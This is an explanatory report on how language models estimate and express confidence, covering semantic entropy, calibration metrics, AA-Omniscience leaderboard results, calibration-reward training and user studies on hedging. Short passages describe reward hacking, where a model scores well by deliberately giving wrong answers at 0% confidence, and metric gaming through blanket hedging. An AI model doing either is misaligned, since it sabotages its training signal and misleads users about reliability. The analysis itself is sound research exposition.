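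Agreement among repeated samples avoids the wording problem in a different way. Farquhar and colleagues developed a version called semantic entropy, which they published in Nature in 2024. Software asks the same question several times, with the randomising step switched on. A language model then compares the replies and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of replies in each group, the semantic entropy is

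H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Ten replies that all name the same station give an entropy of 0. If six name one station, three name another and one names a third, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten name different stations, it is 2.30, the highest possible value for ten replies. High entropy means low confidence. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers differ, applies the same idea with very little compute.

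Researchers can also get a confidence score from a probe on the model's activations if they train the probe on questions where they know whether the model answered correctly. Like a probe for truth, it may fail on types of material that were not in its training data.

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this percentage as text, like the rest of its reply, so the number may not match the token probabilities or the agreement among samples.

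| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities, which some providers withhold | Almost none |
| True-or-false question | The probability of "True", or enough repeats to estimate it | One short call |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | Often about ten more replies, plus comparisons between them |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Almost none after training |
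| Stated percentage | Text only | A few tokens |

Someone using a commercial chatbot can usually rely only on repeated sampling or a stated percentage. The company that makes the model can use all five methods, but none reliably catches an error that the model makes consistently. If the model has firmly learned the wrong station, its token probabilities will be high and its samples will match.

### Calibration and discrimination

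Confidence scores can be good in two ways. They are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of answers with a score of 70% are correct. They discriminate well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

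ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the average confidence of the answers in the bin and acc_b is the share of them that are right. An ECE of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives 50 at 60% and gets 30 right. The first bin is off by ten percentage points and the second is exact, so the ECE is 0.05. The result depends partly on how researchers draw the bins, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin.

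The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and call their scores s₊ and s₋:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ · P(s₊ = s₋)

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. The model in the example has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 800 pairs and ties in 1,000, so the AUROC is 1,300/2,100, or 0.62. This model is nearly calibrated but separates right from wrong answers only a little better than chance.

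The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared gap between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (c − y)²

Lower is better. The example scores 0.205.

Yona and colleagues use an extreme case to show that a perfectly calibrated model can have no discrimination. The model gives every answer a confidence of 60%, and 60% of its answers are right, so its ECE is 0. But every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the score cannot help anyone decide which answers to trust. The model answers every question if the threshold for answering is 50%, and none if it is 75%.

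Suppose another model, also right 60% of the time, gives all its right answers a confidence of 90% and all its wrong ones 80%. Its calibration is poor, with an ECE of 0.38, and its Brier score of 0.262 is worse than the first model's 0.24. Yet its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 85% would remove every error without losing any right answers.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix. With a set of answers already marked right or wrong, a developer can find that this model's answers are always right when it gives 90% and always wrong when it gives 80%, and convert those scores to 100% and 0%. Conversion can't help the model that always gives 60%, because answers with the same score would still share a score afterward.

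### What it costs to decline

Yona and colleagues argue that progress against hallucination is limited by discrimination, a model's ability to separate its true answers from its false ones. They say models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising gaps in their knowledge. They conjecture that recognising these gaps is inherently difficult, because a model may not contain the information needed to do it.

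In a review of published AUROC values for factual questions, most lay between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

They then simulated what such values mean for a model that declines when unsure. The simulated model answers 25% of questions wrongly and has well-calibrated confidence scores, which they matched to results Nakkiran and colleagues published in 2025. Its AUROC is 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers, so a user would see only 36 of every 75.

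Yona and colleagues call this loss the "utility tax". It is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the published range. It falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they say is far above what any reported method achieves on questions that depend on knowledge. Developers are often unwilling to accept this loss, which would explain why so many models guess. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that benchmarks reward guessing, but it also suggests that changing the benchmarks might not be enough. Even with a strong incentive to decline, a model will withhold many right answers if its confidence scores don't separate them well from wrong ones.

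Several other findings support the conjecture. Researchers have documented errors that models make with high internal confidence. Joglekar and colleagues trained a model to confess its misbehaviour and found that this worked for intentional violations but not for hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally. They also plotted leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of short factual questions. Most models answered nearly everything and made many errors, and the few that made fewer errors did so by declining more questions. No model came close to answering most questions and getting nearly all its answers right.

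The evidence is limited because some of the AUROC values come from older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and the 52% figure depends on the shape of the simulated scores as well as on the AUROC. For example, if a quarter of a model's errors had very low confidence and the rest had the same confidence scores as right answers, the model could remove that quarter without losing right answers, but would lose many by removing more. It would also lose fewer right answers if the target were less strict than 5%. The conjecture is therefore best read as a claim about how well current models separate right answers from wrong ones, which newer results can test.

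Yona and colleagues propose letting a model answer when it is uncertain, in words that match its level of doubt. They call this faithful uncertainty. It could preserve many correct answers that would be lost if the model declined, but it would not make the model better at spotting its errors.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures both what a model knows and whether it declines to answer when it does not know. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models answer in their own words and cannot use tools such as web search.

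The benchmark has three main measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with nothing gained or lost for declining.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. It means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. The share of all questions that it answers wrongly is

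wrong share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, is the most accurate model on the late-2026 leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The difference means that it answers about 12% of questions incorrectly. These wrong answers make up 12/21 of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

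Two Google models have the lowest hallucination rates, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, both at 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists Argon's accuracy as 48%, so it answers about 2% of all questions wrongly. Carbon's accuracy is 58% at high effort, but its hallucination rate at that setting is 11%. At medium effort, Carbon must answer fewer than about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which together imply an accuracy of about 65%.

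| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |

Opus 5.5 has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2 but gives more wrong answers. Fable 5.2 knows more, so it has fewer chances to hallucinate, and the hallucination rate doesn't account for this. Someone choosing a model should look at the share of all questions that it answers incorrectly.

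The best choice also depends on how serious an error would be. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, and Fable 5.2 leads Argon by 67 to 46. With a penalty of three points they are almost level, at about 43 and 42. With a penalty of nine, Fable 5.2 falls to about −29 while Argon scores 29. These figures assume that neither model would change its behaviour if it were told about the higher penalty.

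#### Better self-knowledge or more abstention?

Argon's low hallucination rate comes from declining about half of the questions. A low rate alone is not evidence of self-knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with a rate of 8%, and the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B ranked first on an earlier version with 1%. Models of this size can store relatively few facts, so their low rates probably come mostly from declining to answer.

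Carbon's results also suggest that the rate depends heavily on how readily a model answers. The same model has a rate of 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. More reasoning seems to make it answer more questions it then gets wrong. Yona and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucination or made models worse at abstaining.

Still, Argon cannot be declining at random. If it would get 63% of the questions right when made to answer all of them, declining half at random would leave about 31 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions. It actually gets 48 right and 2 wrong, so something in the model distinguishes quite well between the questions it can answer correctly and those it can't.

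How well depends on how many right answers it lost. The leaderboard has no run in which Argon must answer every question, so this number is unknown, but it is possible to work out what different values would imply. Treat the decision to answer or decline as a confidence score with only two values. Its AUROC is

(1 + share of right answers kept − share of wrong answers kept) / 2

The calculation below treats all of Argon's partial answers as refusals.

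| Accuracy if Argon had to answer everything | Right answers lost by declining | AUROC of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 5 of 53 (9%) | 0.93 |
| 63% | 15 of 63 (24%) | 0.85 |
| 73% | 25 of 73 (34%) | 0.79 |

The first row is probably too favourable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's accuracy on the benchmark's original version was five points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older and generally much weaker Google model. If Argon knows at least as much as its predecessor, it lost at least those five points by declining to answer. The last row would require Argon to know nearly as much as Fable 5.2. The middle row would mean it knows about as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 63% on the original version and matched Argon on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability at the time. The middle row seems the most plausible of the three,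 but this is a guess.

If that guess is right, Argon is at the top of the range Yona and colleagues found in the literature, and it loses about as many correct answers as they would predict. Its internal signal may be somewhat better than 0.85, since a graded score usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than a yes-or-no decision based on it. The leaderboard therefore gives some reason to think that discrimination has improved since the studies they reviewed, but no model avoids the trade-off. The models with the fewest errors answer far fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, which still gets about one question in eight wrong.

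The same calculation gives Fable 5.2 an AUROC of at most about 0.71, even if every answer it withheld would have been wrong. But it declines so few questions that its behaviour reveals little about how well it could choose which ones to decline, so this result doesn't show that it has worse self-knowledge than Argon. A fair comparison would require each model to answer every question and give a confidence score, then measure the AUROC of those scores.

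#### Where the improvement came from

When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced its benchmark in November, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best scored only slightly above zero. About a year later, Fable 5.2 scored 67, a large improvement.

Anthropic's recent models support the view that such gains come mainly from knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It therefore got about 24% of all questions wrong. Fable 5.2 gets about 12% wrong, and would get about 15% wrong if only its accuracy had improved. Greater knowledge therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall in errors. This estimate is approximate because the two models answered different versions of the test, although Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored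 on average just two points lower on the new one.

Fable 5.1 did not improve on Fable 5's balance of right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, as would happen if a model started answering questions it had an even chance of getting right.

Google has evidently found a way to make a model decline more selectively than Yona and colleagues' simulation would suggest, at least for the easier part of the reduction in errors. Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 55% of questions correctly on the original version of the test and had a net score of 33, so it got about 22% wrong. Google's Argon answered 50% correctly with a hallucination rate of 15%, so it got 7.5% wrong. That is about two thirds fewer errors, with only about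 a tenth fewer right answers. More knowledge can't explain this unless Argon declined questions that its extra knowledge would have let it answer.

The exact rates should be treated with some caution. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the original test and 4% on v1.1, for which Artificial Analysis removed questions that were too easy and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. The revision alone does not easily explain this drop, since GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%. When a model makes very few errors, a small change in the questions or in how readily it answers can change its rate severalfold.

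### Training for calibrated confidence

A developer can also train a model to give better confidence scores. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For factual or mathematical questions, the program usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as most benchmarks do, so training doesn't reward the model for reporting uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models are often well calibrated when researchers measure confidence by agreement among samples, and that later reinforcement learning damages this calibration.

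The remedy is to reward the confidence as well as the answer, using a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets the best average score by reporting the true probability that it is right. The Brier score has this property. If the true probability is p and the model reports q, its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the penalty is lowest when q equals p. The simpler penalty |q − y| has an expected value of p + q(1 − 2p), which is instead lowest at q = 1 whenever p is above one half. A model trained on that penalty would learn to report 100% for anything it estimated to be more likely than not.

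In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues combined the Brier score with the usual reward for being right. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and then states its confidence q, and the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

Without the y at the start, the reward would contain only the Brier penalty, and a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting 0% confidence. With y included, a model that reports its confidence accurately has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

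Damani and colleagues found that this training greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on types of question the model had not trained on. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse on those questions. In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), Stangel and colleagues instead used the logarithmic rule, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This rule is also proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If a developer added it to the reward for being right, a model that had a 50% chance of being right and reported 50% would score about −0.19 on average (0.5 − 0.69). It could score zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0%. A developer who uses the logarithmic rule has to prevent this, for example by limiting the penalty or by training the confidence separately from the answer.

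Another approach is to train a model directly on when to decline. *TruthRL* (2025) uses different rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. This is simpler, but it builds one threshold into the model. A model that reports a reliable probability is more flexible, since a hospital could require 95% confidence and a quiz app only 50%.

These methods reward a model for using whatever information it has about its own reliability. The Brier score also rewards discrimination, because a calibrated model can lower its penalty further only by raising its confidence in right answers towards 100% and lowering it in wrong ones towards 0%. If Yona and colleagues are right that models often lack the information to do this, that will limit what training can achieve. A model that firmly holds a false belief about a television station will learn to report high confidence in it as long as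 most of its other firm beliefs are true. Training also requires questions whose answers a program can check, so it is harder to apply to long answers or disputed subjects.

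## Putting uncertainty into words

A model with a confidence score can do more than decide whether to answer. It can answer and show its doubt, which keeps right answers that it would lose by declining. Suppose someone asks what time the last train to Ely leaves. The model has learned an old timetable and doesn't know which station the person is leaving from. It could respond in at least four ways:

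| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Hedge | "Probably around 11 pm." |
| Give a number | "Around 11 pm, with about a 60% chance of being right." |
| Ask for missing information | "Which station are you leaving from, and on what day?" |
| Name what would settle the matter | "The operator's timetable for that day will show it." |

A language model can express uncertainty by hedging, giving a number, asking the user a question or pointing to a source. A hedge, a word or phrase that marks a statement as uncertain, is the easiest of these to read but the least precise. A number, such as "70% sure", is more exact but doesn't explain why the model is unsure. A question helps only if the user has the missing fact. For example, a user asking when a train leaves can name the station but can't tell the model whether the timetable has changed. Pointing to the timetable works even if the model can't judge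 its own reliability, but the user then has to look up the answer.

The best response depends on why the model is uncertain. Yona and colleagues point out that a single confidence score cannot distinguish a vague question, where the model should say "it depends on what you meant", from a gap in the model's knowledge, where it should say "I do not recall".

### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues' proposal, faithful uncertainty, concerns hedges and numbers. The doubt in a model's words should match the doubt in its internal state, for each claim separately. To measure the internal side, software asks the model the same question k times and counts how many of the replies A₁, A₂ and so on contradict the claim A:

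conf(A) = 1 − (number of replies that contradict A) / k

The verbal side is called decisiveness, dec(A). It is the probability that a reader would give to A judging only by the wording, and in practice another language model estimates it. The faithfulness of a response is one minus the average gap between the two over all its claims:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |dec(A) − conf(A)|

If six of ten replies to the earlier question about the television station agree on Channel 12 and four name other stations, the confidence is 0.6. "It was Channel 12" has a decisiveness close to 1, so its faithfulness is about 0.6. If readers take "I think it was Channel 12" to mean a 63% chance, its faithfulness is 0.97. Neither score depends on which station is correct.

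Expressing uncertainty faithfully is therefore easier for a model than knowing when it is wrong. The model only has to detect that it might have answered differently, whereas recognising an error would require information about the world that it may not have. Yona and colleagues argue that the information needed for faithful hedging is always present in the model. The drawback is that, by this standard, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time should state it with confidence. They call such cases "honest mistakes" and see more knowledge as the only remedy.

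Adding "probably" to every answer would not help, because wording that never changes can't discriminate between right and wrong answers, even if it is calibrated. Giving every answer a confidence of 60% has the same problem.

The summary score that Yona and colleagues use does not fully exclude this strategy. It averages faithfulness evenly across confidence levels, so a model cannot score well just by being confident about most questions and stating everything flatly. They report that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, and they treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model that asserts everything would score 0.5, but one that called every claim a fifty-fifty guess would be off by only 0.25 on average and so score 0.75, even though its wording would not show which claims it was more confident in. The score should therefore be paired with a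 measure of discrimination, such as the AUROC of the wording.

Training a model to hedge faithfully is also difficult. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) converts confidence scores into phrases, using a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. Yona and colleagues warn that fixed training examples go out of date because the model's knowledge changes during training. If the model has since learned a fact, training it to answer "I'm not sure" teaches it to express uncertainty it no longer has. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a rare name appears, regardless of its internal state.

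### Counting only confident errors as hallucinations

Yona and colleagues would use the word "hallucination" only for errors that a model states without suitable hedging. They call an appropriately hedged error "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

One objection is that hedging relabels errors without removing any. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. The user sees no errors if the model declines to answer, but if it hedges, the user sees about 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and none of the wrong ones count as hallucinations. A developer could therefore lower a model's hallucination rate by having it add "I think" to every answer.

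Yona and colleagues' paper contains most of a reply to this objection, though it does not discuss the objection in this form. They require the doubt a model expresses to match its confidence in each answer, which rules out blanket hedging. They present their proposal as an addition to continued work on making models more knowledgeable. They also think the distinction reflects how trust works between people. Patients do not expect a doctor to know everything, but they expect the doctor to separate a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

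The reply is fair as a point about truthfulness. "Probably around 11 pm" is a weaker claim than "11 pm", and a speaker can have good grounds for it even if the train leaves at 10.40. But the reply does not show that the 40 wrong answers do less harm, because that depends on how readers act on hedges. So a developer who adopts the narrower definition should still publish the share of all answers that are wrong.

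### What models do with an incomplete question

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied the doubt that models express without being asked to. They took 142 factual questions from standard benchmarks and wrote a second version of each that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They put both versions to five openly available models: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

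| Outcome | Complete question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Errors as a share of attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The models asked for clarification or refused in about a third of the incomplete cases (31.7% to 35.9%, depending on the model) and guessed in the rest. The two error rates in the last row cover different sets of questions, because the models didn't answer many of the incomplete ones. A fairer comparison uses the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions of a question. The model was right on the complete version and wrong on the incomplete one in 97 of these cases, and the reverse happened in only 20.

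The models' wording gave readers little warning of errors. Across both versions, the models hedged in only 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and their wording predicted errors barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56). They hedged in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed. A reply such as "if you mean Geronimo, Apache" would have stated the assumption.

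The models probably performed below their best in these tests. Sadi and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting on three models and switched reasoning off on the two Gemmas. More reasoning might have helped a model detect that something was missing. The researchers also told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. They queried the five models, all smaller than the leading commercial systems, in May 2026. The missing referent affected some models much more than others, raising the error rate from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron.

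Some questions and categories were imperfect too. Fourteen questions referred to answer options the models never saw, and without them the error rate rose from 34.1% to 48.8%. The "unhedged" category includes some weak hedges because the raters grouped "likely" with plain statements. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The study is therefore good evidence that default wording is a poor guide to reliability in models of this kind, but weak evidence about the best current ones.

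The two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both had marked for correctness, but Sadi and colleagues found in an audit that both had counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and relabelled 247 replies. A benchmark that made the same mistake would penalise models for asking for clarification, just as ordinary accuracy scoring penalises them for abstaining.

#### The cost of asking

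An assistant's clarifying questions have a side effect on users. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before they saw the assistant's recommendation. Everyone received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as having the lock installed within a week.

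People who had answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including flawed ones. They were more likely to accept a flaw in a part of the task that a question had covered than in other parts. A question about who should install the lock may leave the impression that the assistant has dealt with installation.

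The recommendations also reflected the preferences people had just given, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a more personal answer, though the two also occur together in ordinary use. A model should still ask when it lacks a fact that only the user has, but a developer shouldn't take higher satisfaction as a sign that users are catching more errors.

### A system that grades its assertions

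Developers can choose a model's wording by fixed rules instead of relying on its default, as Cochinescu (2026) does with the software built in *Truth for Believable AI*. The software measures confidence by average token probability and by agreement among repeated samples, and uses the lower value. It picks one of four responses based on that value and the origin of the claim. A "doubtful" hedge stands for about 30% confidence, a "mild" hedge for 60% and a plain assertion for 90%.

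| Origin of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | Decline | Doubtful hedge | Assert |
| A retrieved document | Doubtful hedge | Mild hedge | Assert |
| An inference | Decline | Doubtful hedge | Mild hedge |
| The user | Doubtful hedge | Mild hedge | Mild hedge |

Cochinescu tested the system on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using facts about 60 countries and 120 scripted conversations. No human readers took part. The rate of confident falsehoods fell from 8.7% in a version that asserted everything to 1.8% with the system, while the share of questions answered fell from 92.5% to 83.3%.

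Cochinescu missed three of the targets set in advance. Two were for reducing self-contradiction and for the benefit of tracking where claims came from, and both improvements were smaller than planned. The third was for calibration. A mild hedge stood for a 60% chance of being right, but claims with one were right 96.8% of the time, largely because the rules forbade stating anything inferred without a hedge. The version that asserted everything looked almost perfectly calibrated because about 90% of its answers happened to be right, so the calibration measure again favored wording that never varied.

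After seeing these results, Cochinescu measured whether right answers received firmer wording than wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.66 when the system used only agreement among samples and 0.41, worse than chance, when it used only token probability. For example, the model had given an out-of-date capital an average token probability of 0.94, and the rules turned such errors into plain assertions. A simpler rule that ignored the origin of claims scored at least as well as the full system.

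Sixty facts are too few for a firm conclusion. When Cochinescu accounted for the same facts recurring across conversations, the plausible range for the 0.66 was 0.45 to 0.89, which includes chance level. Still, the experiment illustrates that rules for wording can do harm if the score they rely on is poor.

### How people read probability words

A hedge also has to mean the same thing to the reader as to the system that chose it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined psychological studies into a table of 115 expressions and the probabilities people attach to them. On average, people read "I think" as 63%, "likely" as about 66%, "very likely" as 85% and "almost certain" as 92%.

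Individual readers differ widely from these averages. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which interpretations of "possible" ranged from 17% to 89% and averaged 42%. The same expression also suggests a higher probability when the event is common, so "likely" may suggest a higher probability for rain than for an earthquake. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), five expressions have meanings consistent enough for standard scales in medicine and intelligence work: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". "Possible" is on that list despite its range, so even a standard scale may work better for a group than for one reader.

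Duan and colleagues also fitted a value to each such expression, based on how often GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right when it used the expression in answers to science questions. The value for "very likely" was about 36%, far below the 85% that readers would assume. These values describe the accuracy of the answers, so they do not show how the model understands the words. The value for "likely" was exactly zero, which suggests that some expressions had too few examples for a reliable estimate. A developer can use these values to interpret a model's hedges internally, but readers will still assume the ordinary meanings.

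Models can also misinterpret hedges. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes earlier research in which models translated probability words into numbers much as people do, but their own beliefs about the statement distorted the result more than people's beliefs do. This could skew measurements of faithful uncertainty that use a language model to judge how decisive a sentence sounds. If the model finds a claim implausible, it may interpret "probably" as weaker than a person would.

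Numbers are less vague than words, but readers can interpret them differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A label such as "about 85 in 100 answers like this are right" might prevent some of this confusion.

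### Whether expressed doubt helps readers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025) measured the gap between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the models' information about reliability did not reach them.

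In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and they came in three lengths. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for those that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Long explanations may therefore cancel part of the effect of training a model to hedge.

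Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the model's wording happened to match its internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the strongest evidence that expressing uncertainty faithfully can work, but the study only simulated a faithful model by selecting cases afterward, and the models it used are now old.

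Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates but did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, people gave their own answers after reading the model's, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one.

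*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar outcome. Confidence scores led people to accept high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but decisions did not improve, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

#### Later studies

Studies from 2026 mostly find that signs of confidence have small or mixed effects on readers. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of an answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a medicine. Some answers had a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a figure of 85% or 30%. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62, so people on average rated even the low-confidence answers as fairly accurate.

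After the researchers revealed which answers were right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. But trust fell further on average among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer cautious indicators. The study measured ratings of one screenshot, so it doesn't show what people would do with an answer that mattered to them.

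Explaining an AI's uncertainty may add little. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some people received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, some an explanation of its verdict and some no explanation. The three groups were almost equally confident in their own decisions (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale) and reported relying on the AI to almost the same degree. However, people were a little more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

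The placement of a warning can matter more than its presence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on individual tokens, on the relations stated in an answer, and on the whole answer. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more often. A mark on the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marks on relations also lowered this confidence, but they led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches. People seem to have used these marks as a substitute for checking, though hedges are meant to encourage it.

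### Do hedges make people discard correct answers?

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedging lowered people's confidence and their rate of acceptance without improving accuracy. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

This is a serious problem for Yona and colleagues' proposal, because its main advantage over declining to answer is that it preserves right answers. If readers throw away every hedged answer, they lose the right ones too, as if the model had declined. If they ignore the hedges, hedged errors do as much harm as confident ones. The proposal works only if readers do something between these extremes, such as checking a hedged answer before acting on it.

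How much readers would lose by discarding hedged answers depends on how well the hedges separate wrong answers from right ones. In Sadi and colleagues' study, 64% of hedged answers were wrong. A reader who discarded them all would lose about 36 right answers for every 64 wrong ones avoided, and would still accept the three quarters of wrong answers that had no hedge. For those models, failing to hedge wrong answers was a bigger problem than the loss of right ones. If hedged answers were right 60% of the time, like those marked "probably" in the earlier example, the reader would discard more right answers than wrong ones.

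Discarding a right answer is not always a mistake. Under the penalty formula given earlier, someone should act on an answer with a 60% chance of being right only if the harm from an error is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a right answer. That is usually true for a quiz but usually not for a dose of medicine, so a reader who rejects a hedged dose has used the hedge correctly, even if the dose later proves right.

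The objection is therefore strongest against vague or uniform hedges, and against hedges on questions where the reader has no other source, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. It is weaker where the answer is easy to check. A person who reads "probably around 11 pm, but check the operator's timetable" can find the right time in a minute, and loses little if the model was right.

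## Knowing and showing sources

Readers can see from a hedge that an answer may be wrong, and they can check it if the answer also links to the right source page. Source awareness is a system's ability to identify where a statement comes from, judge how good that source is, and show the source to readers. Systems can have one of these abilities without the others, and most commercial products are better at showing sources than at choosing them.

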